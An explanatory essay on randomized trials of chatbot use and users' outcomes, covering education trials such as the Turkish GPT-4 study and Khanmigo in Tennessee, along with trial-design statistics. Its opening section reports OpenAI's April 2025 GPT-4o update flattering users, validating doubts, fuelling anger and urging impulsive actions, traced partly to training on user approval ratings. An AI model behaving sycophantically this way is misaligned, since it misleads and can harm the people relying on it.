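# Randomized trials of chatbot use and users' real-world outcomes

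## How a randomized trial can show whether a chatbot helps its users

In a randomized controlled trial, chance decides who gets which treatment, so researchers can attribute later differences between the groups to the treatment. Medical researchers have used this method for more than 75 years, and *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a report of such a trial should contain. More recently, researchers have applied the method to conversational AI systems such as ChatGPT. They assign some people to use a chatbot and others to use a different version or none, then measure what they learn, how lonely or depressed they are, how fast they work, or how well they make decisions.

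Companies that build chatbots also run experiments, but usually to find out whether people like a new version and come back to it. Whether the chatbot helps those people is a different question, as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, found out in April 2025.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic and tended to affirm users' views whether or not those views had merit. According to OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. When one user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version.

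OpenAI had tested the update on prepared sets of questions, and staff had chatted with it to judge its manner. The company had also run an A/B test, in which a small group of users gets the new version while others keep the old one. It compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. Four employees told reporters that users preferred the new version's replies and were more likely to come back to it daily (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*).

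Some expert testers, however, had said that the model "felt" slightly off, and the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it too eager to prolong the conversation and validate the user. OpenAI's launch process included no specific test for sycophancy, so the company had to weigh these impressions against favourable numbers, and it went with the numbers. "Unfortunately, this was the wrong call," OpenAI wrote afterwards, adding that its A/B tests "didn't have the right signals".

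The A/B test was also a poor place to catch this fault because it partly measured users' approval, and OpenAI had trained the model partly to win that approval. In training, OpenAI scores a model's replies and adjusts the model to produce more of the high-scoring ones. For this update, it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scores, which it believes helped weaken the signal that had held sycophancy in check. OpenAI had already conceded in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

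OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, counted "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic, including the version OpenAI had restored. When OpenAI set GPT-4o's retirement for 13 February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day, which Fortune (2026) put at about 100,000 people, and some of them protested.

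OpenAI withdrew the update because of how its replies read and because users complained. It published no comparison of how people fared with the new and old versions. The episode is good evidence that testing whether users like a chatbot's replies can miss a serious fault, but it doesn't show how much harm the update did.

Thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and return visits are usage metrics, which record how much people use a product or how they rate it. They don't directly measure outcomes in people's lives, such as whether someone learned algebra or felt less alone a month later. Usage is some evidence of benefit, since people tend to drop tools that fail them. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) defends counting return visits because they show that ChatGPT "is useful enough to come back to", but it also concedes that "less time in the product is a sign it worked". For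 example, someone who gets a clear explanation of a lab result may stay away for a week, while someone who gets flattery may return that evening and raise the daily usage figures.

### Comparing heavy users with light users

The cheapest way to study outcomes is to ask people how much they use chatbots and how they are doing. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 20,847 adults in April and May 2025. Among those who used AI at least daily, 32% had symptoms of at least moderate depression, compared with 26% of the rest. Daily users still had 29% higher odds of these symptoms after adjustment for age, gender, education, income and other background factors, and social media habits did not explain the gap.

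The researchers warn against concluding that chatbots depress people, because their data are "equally consistent" with depression leading people to use more AI, or with neither causing the other. The last possibility includes confounding, in which a third factor affects both. For example, insomnia may lower a person's mood and also leave them awake at night with a phone. Researchers can adjust for factors they asked about, but this survey could not rule out others, such as earlier psychiatric diagnoses. Symptoms also did not rise steadily with use. People who used AI once a day scored 1.08 points higher than non-users on a 27-point depression scale, and people who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher, though the margins of error overlap too much to read much into the difference.

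Following the same people over time helps somewhat, because it shows what came first. Folk and Dunn, in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries over 12 months. People who felt less socially connected went on to use chatbots more for company, a pattern that would make chatbots look harmful in a single survey. But more chatbot use also predicted more loneliness later on a different measure, a single question about emotional isolation. Folk and Dunn rightly urge caution. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that the surveys came four months apart, and a lot can happen to a person in that time. Folk and Dunn asked about breakups, house moves and a few other upheavals, but they couldn't ask about everything that might have happened.

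The bias can also make the chatbot look better than it is. J-PAL's *Rural Sanitation in Indonesia*, a teaching case from a research centre that specialises in randomized trials, gives the example of an optional after-school tutoring programme. The children who sign up may be more motivated than the others, in which case comparing the two groups' exam scores will make the tutoring look more effective than it is. They may instead have lower grades, which will make it look less effective.

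Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; three of those people died. Investigators can learn from such cases how a conversation went wrong, but they can't work out from the cases alone how many crises ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would have had without it.

### What random assignment adds

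If researchers randomly assign 1,000 of 2,000 volunteers to use a chatbot, both groups will have roughly equal numbers of lonely, sleepless and ambitious people. They will also be roughly balanced on traits that nobody thought to ask about. Hopewell and colleagues describe this as balancing "both known and unknown" factors, and it is the main advantage of random assignment. Random assignment also lets researchers calculate how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one they see. The balance is only approximate, and small trials can end up with uneven groups, so in trials of fewer than about 200 people researchers often randomize separately within subgroups, such as age groups.

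Randomization guards against pre-existing differences between groups only when the groups were assigned at random. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial of 981 people in autumn 2024. The researchers randomly assigned chatbot versions and conversation topics, and detected no significant effects of either. The heaviest users fared worst, but they had chosen how much to use the chatbot, so heavy use may not be the cause.

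An A/B test has the same strength, because it is a randomized trial. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on improving a chatbot already in public use, describes the routine. For every model update, the developers randomly assign users to the new model or the current one. They judge the result by "engagement breadth", which rests on whether each user engaged at all in a given period, and "engagement depth", the amount of engagement among those who did. They express each as a percentage lift:

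lift = 100 × (average in the test group ÷ average in the control group − 1)

If 30% of control users chat on a given day and 33% of test users do, the lift is 10%. Because users were assigned at random, the developers can be fairly confident that the new model caused the rise, but they can't tell from the lift whether the extra conversations helped anyone.

Usage and revenue can rise when a product serves its users worse, a problem search engine companies faced long before chatbot companies did. Kohavi and colleagues (2012) describe an experiment at Microsoft's Bing in which a bug gave users very poor search results. The bug looked like an improvement on two of the company's key measures: queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, presumably because people who could not find what they wanted searched again and clicked on advertisements instead.

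*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) describes a way to predict which chatbot changes deserve a live test, based on whether users return within six hours and on engagement over seven days. Its ethics section says that "the optimization target is not user welfare" and warns that such screening can lead developers to discard a change that would have helped users. To find out whether a change helps users, a company could keep its random assignment and give both groups a test or questionnaire some weeks later, though choosing good measures is a separate problem. Both groups in an ordinary A/B test have a chatbot, so the test can show which version does better, but not whether either is better than no chatbot.

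### The parts of a trial

For example, a school district that wants to know whether a tutoring chatbot improves mathematics scores could draw lots to decide which students use it. Each group formed by the draw is an *arm*. The *comparator* is what the students without the chatbot do instead, and the meaning of the result depends on it. If they get no extra help, the trial can show that the chatbot is better than nothing, but an hour with a textbook might be too. If they spend the same hours with a human tutor, an advantage for the chatbot is much harder to show. Other common comparators are a waiting list, some other activity and a different chatbot.

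Before the trial starts, the district should name a *primary outcome*, the measure by which it will judge the trial, such as the score on the state examination in June. It should also publish its hypotheses and plan of analysis before anyone sees the data, a step called *preregistration*. Otherwise, researchers could test many results and report one that arose by chance. By convention, they call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time. According to Hopewell and colleagues, if researchers check a useless treatment at five points during a trial and count any significant result as a success, the risk of a false alarm rises to about 19%. Measuring many outcomes and reporting the best one has a similar effect. In medicine, published outcomes often differ from the registered ones, and the changes frequently favour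 significant results.

Trials measure outcomes on different scales, so researchers often convert effects into *standard deviations* (SD), the usual spread of scores between people. Depression scores in the survey by Perlis and colleagues had an SD of 6.7 points, so the 1.08-point gap between once-a-day users and non-users was about 0.16 SD. An improvement of 0.10 SD would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 54th percentile.

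Detecting a small effect requires a large trial. *Statistical power* is the chance that a trial of a given size detects an effect of a given size, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. With two equal arms and the usual 5% significance threshold, 80% power requires roughly 15.7 ÷ d² people per arm, where d is the effect in SD. That is about 390 people per arm for an effect of 0.20 SD and about 1,570 for 0.10 SD. A finding of "no significant effect" in a trial with 50 people per arm therefore does little to rule out effects of this size. The *confidence interval* is more informative because it gives the range of effects compatible with the data, which is wide in a small trial.

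*Attrition*, the loss of participants before researchers measure the outcome, can also distort a trial's results. Jabir, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Attrition in Conversational Agent–Delivered Mental Health Interventions*, pooled 41 randomized trials of mental health chatbots, all of which predate ChatGPT. About 22% of people in the chatbot arms dropped out, and in trials longer than eight weeks they were clearly more likely to do so than people in the comparison arms. Equal losses mostly reduce statistical power, but unequal losses can create a false effect. In an exercise from J-PAL, 79% of households in a sanitation programme end up with a toilet, against 60% of the others, a gain of 19 percentage points. If half of the programme households without a toilet refuse the final survey, the apparent gain rises to 28 points. A therapy chatbot would likewise look more effective than it is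 if the users it didn't help stopped answering questionnaires.

### Being offered a chatbot and using it

Not every student offered the tutor will use it. Suppose 60% do, nobody in the other arm does, and at the end of the year the students who were offered it score 0.06 standard deviations higher on average. This difference is the *effect of being offered the tool*, or intention-to-treat effect. It counts all students in the arm they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they ever logged in.

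What did the tutor do for the students who used it? Comparing them with the students who ignored the offer would bring back the old trouble, since the two groups chose for themselves. But the 0.06 is an average over both, and if the offer did nothing for the 40% who ignored it, the users must account for all of it:

0.06 = 0.60 × (effect on users) + 0.40 × 0

effect on users = 0.06 ÷ 0.60 = 0.10 SD

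That is the *effect of actual use*. The zero in the first line assumes that the offer changes nothing for people who do not take it up. EGAP's methods guide *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect* calls this assumption the exclusion restriction. It can easily fail in a classroom, because teachers may rearrange their lessons around the new tool, or users may pass on what they learn to classmates who don't use it. If the non-users gained even 0.03 SD in this way, the effect on users would be 0.08 SD instead of 0.10.

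People in the comparison arm can use a general-purpose chatbot at home, so researchers divide the difference in outcomes between the arms by the difference in use. If 60% of the arm offered the chatbot and 20% of the comparison arm use one, a 0.06 SD difference in outcomes becomes 0.06 ÷ 0.40 = 0.15 SD. This assumes that the offer didn't discourage anyone who would otherwise have used the chatbot. The margin of error grows by about the same factor as the estimate, so the division doesn't make the result more certain.

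The 0.06 is more useful to a head teacher deciding whether to buy the tutor, because some of next year's students will ignore the tutor too. A student who means to use it will care more about the 0.10, though that figure describes only the students who used the tutor because it was offered, and those who ignored it might have gained more or less from it. The 0.10 also depends on what counts as use. If one login is enough, it averages students who tried the tutor for five minutes with students who worked with it every evening.

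## Homework help and unaided exams: a GPT-4 trial in a Turkish high school

A pupil who practises with a chatbot may hand in better work without learning more mathematics, so researchers have to test the pupil without the chatbot to measure learning. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues did this with nearly a thousand pupils at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. They released the results in 2024 as *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* and published them in PNAS in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*.

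### The three arms

The trial ran in about fifty classes in grades 9 to 11. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session, a teacher went over a topic on the board, pupils worked through practice problems, and then they sat an exam with books and laptops closed. Each exam problem used the same idea as one of the practice problems. The practice problems and the exam both counted towards pupils' grades.

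The arms differed only in the practice period. Pupils in the control arm had their textbook and notes. Pupils in the "GPT Base" arm also had a laptop with a chat window running GPT-4. The researchers gave GPT-4 the text of each problem and a short instruction to help. Pupils in the "GPT Tutor" arm had the same window, but the researchers also gave GPT-4 the correct solution to each problem, a list of common mistakes, and teachers' advice on responding to those mistakes. They instructed it to ask what the pupil had tried, give small hints, and never give the full solution.

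One problem was to find the line through the point (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. If a pupil asked for the answer, GPT Base would usually give one. GPT Tutor would ask what the pupil knew about the slopes of parallel lines. If the pupil then said the slope was 2, it would point out that the slope can't be read directly from an equation in that form.

The researchers assigned whole classes to the arms. The groups were still comparable because the school places pupils in ordinary classes at random. It doesn't do this for honours classes, so the researchers excluded them from the main analysis. They also excluded pupils who had not completed a survey, which left 839 pupils. In five class sessions, pupils did not get the chatbot, for example because the laptops arrived late. The researchers kept these pupils in their assigned arms, so the results show the effect of being offered the tool.

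### Better practice, worse exams

The table shows the control arm's average score out of 100. For each of the other two arms, it shows that average plus the estimated effect of the arm's chatbot.

| Arm | Practice, with the tool | Exam, without it |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Plain chat raised practice scores by 48% and the tutor version raised them by 127%. On the exam, pupils who had practised with plain chat scored 17% lower than pupils who had no chatbot. This drop is about 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to roughly the 42nd percentile.

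The size of the 17% loss is uncertain. The figure comes from an analysis that adjusts for earlier grades, teachers and graders, and its confidence interval runs from a loss of about 1 point to a loss of about 10. The preregistered analysis, a simpler comparison of averages, gave a loss of 3.5 points, or about 11%. The researchers found a loss in every version of the analysis they tried, so I am more confident that there was a loss than I am about its size.

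The tutor version had no detectable effect on exam scores. The confidence interval runs from about 3 points below the control arm to 2 points above it. Pupils who used the tutor had more than doubled their practice scores, but on the unaided exam they did about as well as pupils who had worked from a textbook.

After each exam, the researchers asked pupils how much they had learned and how well they had done. Pupils in the plain-chat arm gave much the same answers as the control arm, although they had scored worse. Pupils in the tutor arm rated their performance higher than the control pupils rated theirs, although they had not scored higher. The researchers also asked how many minutes of exam time pupils would give up to have the chatbot's help. Those who had used plain chat offered about two minutes more than the control arm, and those who had used the tutor offered nearly four minutes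 more. A company that relied on ratings like these would have had no sign that plain chat was lowering exam scores.

### What pupils asked for

The researchers kept all the conversations. In the plain-chat arm, about 31% of pupils' first messages on a problem amounted to "What is the answer?", and many others were just the problem pasted in. In the tutor arm, the chatbot didn't give pupils the answer when they asked for it. By the last of the four sessions, their most common first message had become their own attempt at an answer, followed by a request for help. They also sent more messages per problem and spent 13% more time with the chatbot than pupils in the plain-chat arm.

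Plain chat might instead have done harm by teaching pupils wrong methods. When the researchers gave GPT Base each of the 57 practice problems ten times, it answered correctly only 51% of the time.

GPT-4's mistakes in reasoning lowered practice scores, but Bastani and colleagues found no sign that they lowered scores on the matching exam questions, where pupils should have lost most if the mistakes had caused their losses on the exam. GPT-4's arithmetic slips lowered practice scores about as much, even though pupils who were following the solutions should have caught more of them. The researchers conclude that pupils were mostly copying. The evidence is indirect, since nobody randomly assigned pupils to copy, but it fits pupils' messages to GPT-4 well.

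Unlike plain chat, the tutor version had the correct solutions and withheld them from students, and the trial can't show how much each change contributed. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reviewed six trials, including this one, that randomly steered learners towards different ways of using the same AI tool. In four, steering learners towards doing more of the thinking themselves raised their later test scores by between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations. In another, written guidance led students to paste in fewer questions but did not raise their exam scores.

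A tutor that withholds answers works only if pupils keep using it. In the Turkish classrooms, a teacher and a staff member made sure nobody opened another website. A pupil doing homework alone can ask ordinary ChatGPT instead, which is one reason results may differ in ordinary schools.

### An AI tutor against a good class

Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2024) also tested GPT-4 in the same autumn and got a much better result, reported in *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*. Their 194 participants were taking Harvard's largest physics course. The trial was a crossover, in which every participant gets both treatments in random order. One group studied surface tension at home with an AI tutor while the other learned it in class, and the following week they swapped for a lesson on fluid flow. As in Turkey, the tutor had step-by-step solutions from the teaching staff and was instructed to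 reveal only one step at a time.

Students took a short quiz right after each lesson. The median score was 2.75 beforehand, 4.5 after the AI lesson and 3.5 after the class. The gain was therefore 1.75 points with the AI tutor and 0.75 in the class, which is why the researchers wrote that students learned "more than twice as much". The median student spent 49 minutes with the tutor, while the class took about an hour.

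This result is impressive because the comparison students had well-rated instructors and spent the class solving problems in groups, whereas the Turkish control pupils had a textbook. But the quiz didn't count towards anyone's grade, and students took it immediately after first encountering the topic, so it didn't measure what they still knew at the end of the semester. Also, although 194 students took both lessons, the main comparison uses only 142 scores from the AI lessons and 174 from the classes. If weaker students were more likely to be missing after the AI lesson, the tutor would look better than it was.

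The abstract of the 2025 journal version, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, claims only that students learned "significantly more". Kestin and colleagues suggest using the tutor to introduce material before class, not to replace teachers, and keeping class time for harder problems and group work.

### A tutor that chooses the next problem

Two members of the Turkish team, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, later worked on a tutor that does more than answer questions. Chung, Zhang and colleagues report a trial of this tutor in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The trial took place in a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei from January to June 2025. GPT-4o drafted the practice problems, and teaching assistants checked them before pupils saw them.

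All the pupils used the same chatbot, which avoided giving answers until they had made a real effort. The researchers randomized the order of the practice problems. Pupils in the control arm worked through a fixed sequence from easy to hard. In the other arm, an algorithm estimated how well each pupil had mastered the topic from their attempts at the code and the kinds of questions they asked the chatbot, then chose the next problem from four levels of difficulty. A pupil who kept asking for the answer would get a lower estimate than one who asked what a particular line of code did.

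At the end of the course, the pupils took a written exam without digital devices. Those with the personalized sequence scored 0.15 SD higher than the other group (confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.28). Beginners gained 0.22 SD, while pupils who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. Both groups completed about the same number of problems. The researchers think the gain came from pupils spending more time and effort on each problem, but they can't be sure because they didn't randomize effort.

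Chung and colleagues equate 0.15 SD with as much as six to nine months of schooling. That assumes pupils in a strong school system gain 0.20 to 0.30 SD a year, which is only a rough guide for a Python exam. The analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 pupils who took part, because the rest dropped out, were suspected of cheating or were excluded for other reasons. Dropout was similar in the two arms. Still, an unaided exam after five months is a much harder test than a quiz after one lesson. Because every pupil had the chatbot, the trial shows the value of choosing problems well but not whether pupils would have learned less without the chatbot.

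### Ordinary ChatGPT, tested twice

The Turkish pupils may have done badly because plain chatbots are bad for learning, or because of how they used one. Contractor and Reyes tested ordinary ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, in a trial at Middlebury College in the United States in spring 2025. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay about it, and randomly chose which students could use AI. All the students then took a test without AI, and returned about a week later for another test and another essay, again without AI.

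Students who had been allowed to use AI scored 0.28 SD higher on the immediate test and 0.21 SD higher on the test a week later, though the later gain was just short of statistical significance. The immediate gain may be slightly inflated because more students in the AI arm broke the rules during that test. Excluding those who admitted it reduces the gain to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules during the later test. Even with these caveats, the results show no sign of the harm seen in Turkey.

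These students mostly used the chatbot differently. Of those who used it, 61% used it only as an aid, chiefly by asking for explanations, and 9% had it do the work for them. The second group was probably about half a dozen people. Graders rated their first essays 1.5 SD above the control arm's, but the essays they wrote a week later without AI were slightly below the control arm's. They had chosen to work this way, so other differences between them and their classmates may explain some of the drop.

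The Turkish result also looks unusual compared with other studies of AI and learning. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 of them and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). Those studies tested very different tools against very different alternatives, so the average doesn't predict the effect of any one chatbot.

Longer-term evidence is less encouraging, but it doesn't come from randomized trials. According to the trade publication PPC Land, Strömberg, Lei and Wu followed 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils for 30 months and found that AI raised homework scores by 18% and lowered closed-book exam scores by 20%. Contractor and Reyes add that the losses were concentrated among the pupils who finished their homework fastest, while AI users who took as long as non-users scored the same. This pattern would appear if copying lowered exam scores, but also if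 pupils who were losing interest in school were the ones who copied.

### When nobody takes the chatbot away

In November 2025, Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues asked 1,053 first-year students at Bocconi University in Italy to write up to 180 words on how to get alumni to notice and use the university's merchandise shop (*Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?*, 2026). Some students had ChatGPT with GPT-4o, some received a short training in causal reasoning (explaining why a plan should work and when it would fail), some had both, and some had neither.

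Graders scored the recommendations from 1 to 5 on how well they would achieve those two aims. The control arm averaged about 2.1, and ChatGPT raised scores by 0.86 points. Roughly half of that gain remained after the researchers accounted for writing style, the number of ideas and similar features. The training didn't raise scores, but it made students' ideas more varied, and graders tended to give unusual ideas lower scores. ChatGPT without the training left the variety of ideas across students about the same. The researchers randomized 13 classes, not 1,053 individuals, so one unusual class could shift these figures more than the size of the trial suggests.

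The 0.86-point gain that Asirvatham and colleagues found is comparable to the practice gain in Turkey, because students had ChatGPT while they did the work that graders marked. If Bastani and colleagues had stopped after the practice sessions, they would have reported that plain chat improved pupils' mathematics by 48%. Asirvatham and colleagues acknowledge that they "cannot say" whether students acquired any knowledge or merely obtained a better answer.

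Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI. In its announcement of the results, *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026), the company wrote that students "weren't simply handing over their assignments to ChatGPT". That claim goes further than the paper, in which the researchers write that their design doesn't trace how students were thinking. OpenAI concedes that a polished answer now reveals less about what a student understands.

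### If AI is always at hand

The unaided exam may be the wrong test. Few people worry that accountants who use spreadsheets are slow at long division. If today's pupils will always have a chatbot, the test should measure how well they do with one, and by that measure even plain chat helped.

I think this is right for some tasks. Someone who runs a university shop wants a good plan for selling more sweatshirts, and it makes little difference whether they could have written it alone. But being able to do the work alone matters for a pupil who faces a closed-book university entrance exam, or one who has to understand slopes this year to follow calculus in two years.

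Bastani and colleagues argue that ChatGPT differs from a calculator because it can take over a much wider range of intellectual work and is often wrong, so people need the underlying skill to check it. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, Hamsa Bastani worries that people who rely on these tools "won't actually build those fundamental skills" needed to use the tools well.

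The point about errors was strong in 2023, when GPT-4 got half of these problems wrong and pupils copied the mistakes. It is much weaker now that leading models rarely fail at school mathematics. But better models also make scores on aided practice less informative. For problems that GPT-4 solved reliably, Bastani and colleagues' estimates imply a practice gain of about 36 points with plain chat and 34 with the tutor. When the chatbot's answers are right, pupils who copy them score about the same as pupils who work through hints. On the matching exam questions, the estimate for plain chat is a loss of 3.5 points, which is too imprecise to show whether a more accurate chatbot would do less harm.

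The Bocconi trial offers a little support for the remaining argument, that people need some skill of their own to get the most out of AI. Students who had both the training and ChatGPT explained their reasoning more fully and had more varied ideas than students who had only ChatGPT, so the training still affected their work when they had the chatbot. The training didn't raise their marks, though. Programmers who learned a new tool with AI also did worse when tested without AI, but an unaided test doesn't show whether skill helps people use AI.

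None of these trials directly tested how much the unaided exam matters. Researchers could do so by returning to the Turkish pupils a year later, giving them all a good chatbot and setting problems harder than any they had practised. If the pupils who had copied did as well as the others, the exam would matter much less than Bastani and colleagues think.

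## AI tutors in ordinary schools: Tennessee, Sierra Leone and the UK

The Turkish pupils used their chatbots in only four closely supervised sessions. A school that buys an AI tutor needs it to work for months, with whatever attention its teachers can spare. Several newer trials come closer to those conditions.

### Khanmigo in Tennessee

Khan Academy offers exercises and videos online. In 2023, with early access to GPT-4, it launched Khanmigo, a chatbot tutor that gives hints and asks guiding questions but doesn't supply answers. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) report a trial of Khanmigo in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, during the 2024–25 and 2025–26 school years.

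The pupils were behind in mathematics and already attended daily small-group remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy, with Khanmigo one click away. The other grades served as controls and kept their usual sessions. In 14 of the 18 schools, teachers of the control grades used other practice software without a chatbot, such as IXL or Zearn.

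Pupils in the grades that got the programme gained about 0.06 SD more over a school year than pupils in the control grades. The estimate was 0.02 SD in the first year and 0.08 SD in the second, but the difference could easily be chance. The evidence of any gain is fairly good but not overwhelming. In the preregistered term-by-term analysis, the gain is statistically significant by the usual method but just short of significance (p = 0.051) by a method better suited to a small number of groups. The researchers also named Tennessee's annual state test as a primary outcome, and those results are still to come.

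Oreopoulos and Low also give a larger figure, 0.14 SD, for a full year of active participation, which means having a place in the remedial sessions, whether or not the pupil ever wrote to Khanmigo. Pupils leave the sessions when their scores improve, and by spring 2026 about 40% of the sample had left. The researchers kept these pupils in the analysis because dropping them would have removed the ones who had improved most. In the second year, pupils in the treated grades were in the sessions for about 61% of their terms on average, and dividing 0.084 by 0.61 gives about 0.14. This calculation assumes that pupils got no benefit from the programme in the terms after they left it. If they did benefit, 0.14 is too high.

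Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, prefers this figure. The researchers calculated it by division, though Khan writes in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* that they got it when they "isolated only the students who stayed" in the programme. When they did restrict the analysis to pupils still in the sessions, as a check, the effect per term hardly changed. Khan's point about the comparator is better supported. Most control grades had rival software, so the trial measures what Khan Academy adds to the products a district already uses, which is a harder test than a comparison with nothing.

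### What the chat logs show

The trial had no group assigned to Khan Academy without Khanmigo, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the chatbot. Oreopoulos and Low compare their estimate of 0.0072 SD per hour of practice with earlier, non-randomized research on Khan Academy without AI. That research found gains of 0.0047 SD per hour on average and 0.0086 in the classrooms that used the time best. Because their estimate falls between those figures, they conclude that the achievement data can be explained without the AI tutor.

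They also had the chat logs of 563 pupils from the second year. Of these pupils, 96% wrote to Khanmigo at least once, but the median pupil wrote on only a third of the days they practised. The median pupil wrote in 17% of the exercise sessions where they made a mistake, which is when a tutor should be most useful.

Only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning, such as asking what "perpendicular" means. Another 39% were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, and 24% were clicks on suggested prompts. In the rest, pupils typed things like "idk", demanded the answer or went off topic (one asked for an essay on the history of pizza).

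These logs are strong evidence that most pupils got little tutoring, so we can learn little from the trial about the effects of regular tutoring by Khanmigo. Even so, a few well-timed hints could have helped, and a bare "48" is a normal answer to a tutor's question. The researchers also found that pupils who mastered more skills gained more on the test, but pupils who chatted more did not gain more after adjusting for skills mastered. This is weak evidence against the chatbot, because pupils chose how much to chat, and if Khanmigo helped them master skills, adjusting for skills would hide that benefit.

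It is also unclear from the logs why pupils did not write to Khanmigo. Oreopoulos and Low suspect low motivation and reluctance to ask for help. Khan agrees that these mattered but also blames the design, because pupils had to open the chat themselves. But when Khan Academy made the chat window open by default in late January 2026, pupils wrote no more often than before, which counts against a simple version of the design explanation. Khan Academy has since rebuilt the product so that Khanmigo takes part throughout practice, but that version reached schools after the trial.

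Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) describes a study of another little-used AI tutor, a literacy program in two districts with many poor families. Schools expected children to complete two 30-minute sessions a week, but the children averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in the other, according to LA School Report. The researchers also assigned human tutors to encourage some of the children, which raised use but not achievement. Carly Robinson, one of the researchers, told Chalkbeat that they "never really got close enough to the dosage needed" to find out whether the tutor works.

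The Tennessee programme cost about $15 per pupil per year, so a school loses little money if pupils rarely use it. Intensive human tutoring produces gains of 0.2 to 0.4 SD a year but costs several thousand dollars per pupil.

### Guided Learning in Sierra Leone

Pupils in Sierra Leone spent much more time with their AI tutor. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI, 2026) reports a trial of Guided Learning, a mode of Google's Gemini chatbot that leads users through a problem with questions. The trial covered 1,763 pupils aged 13 or older in 12 junior secondary schools, from 6 October to 5 December 2025. Guided Learning ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first six weeks and Gemini 3.0 Pro after that.

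The researchers randomly assigned about half of the 48 mathematics classes to Guided Learning and the rest to standard lessons, randomizing within each school and grade. Guided Learning classes used Gemini in two of their four weekly mathematics periods for eight weeks. In these periods, teachers introduced a topic, had pupils work on it in pairs with Gemini, and then led a class discussion. Control classes had the same number of mathematics periods, without Gemini. Their teachers had attended the same day of training, and many taught classes in both arms.

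At the end of the term, pupils in the Guided Learning classes scored 0.258 SD higher (confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49), enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile.

This estimate adjusts for pupils' scores at the start of the term, so it covers only the 1,423 pupils who sat both tests. A simpler comparison of all 1,637 pupils who sat the final test gives 0.216 SD and isn't statistically significant. In the trial plan, Fab AI's *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning*, the evaluators promised to treat both as main results and interpret them together. The two estimates are fairly close, and adjusting makes sense because the Guided Learning classes started slightly behind. But the trial was only just large enough, since an adjusted estimate below about 0.23 SD would not have been significant. If the true effect is smaller than that, the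 trial could have detected it only by overestimating it.

Stronger pupils also gained more. The researchers' estimates imply a gain of about 0.45 SD for a pupil who started one SD above average and about 0.05 SD for one who started one SD below. The whole gain came from grade 8, where it was about 0.35 SD. In grade 7, pupils with Gemini did slightly worse than the control pupils, by 0.08 SD. Only 16 of the 48 classes were in grade 7, so that small loss may be due to chance, but the trial provides no evidence that Guided Learning helped the younger pupils.

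### Why researchers assign whole classes

A teacher can't easily give half a class a chatbot-led lesson, and pupils without the chatbot would look over their neighbours' shoulders. Assigning whole classes or grades avoids this but costs statistical power. Pupils in the same class share a teacher and lose the same lessons to power cuts, so their scores tend to move together, and each extra pupil adds less information than a pupil from somewhere else would. The usual formula for the cost is:

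design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of pupils per class and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. Fab AI planned for 30 pupils per class and a ρ of 0.07 after accounting for differences between schools and grades, which gives 1 + 29 × 0.07 = 3.03. The trial therefore needed about three times as many pupils as one that assigned them individually, and a class of 30 provided about as much information as ten individually assigned pupils.

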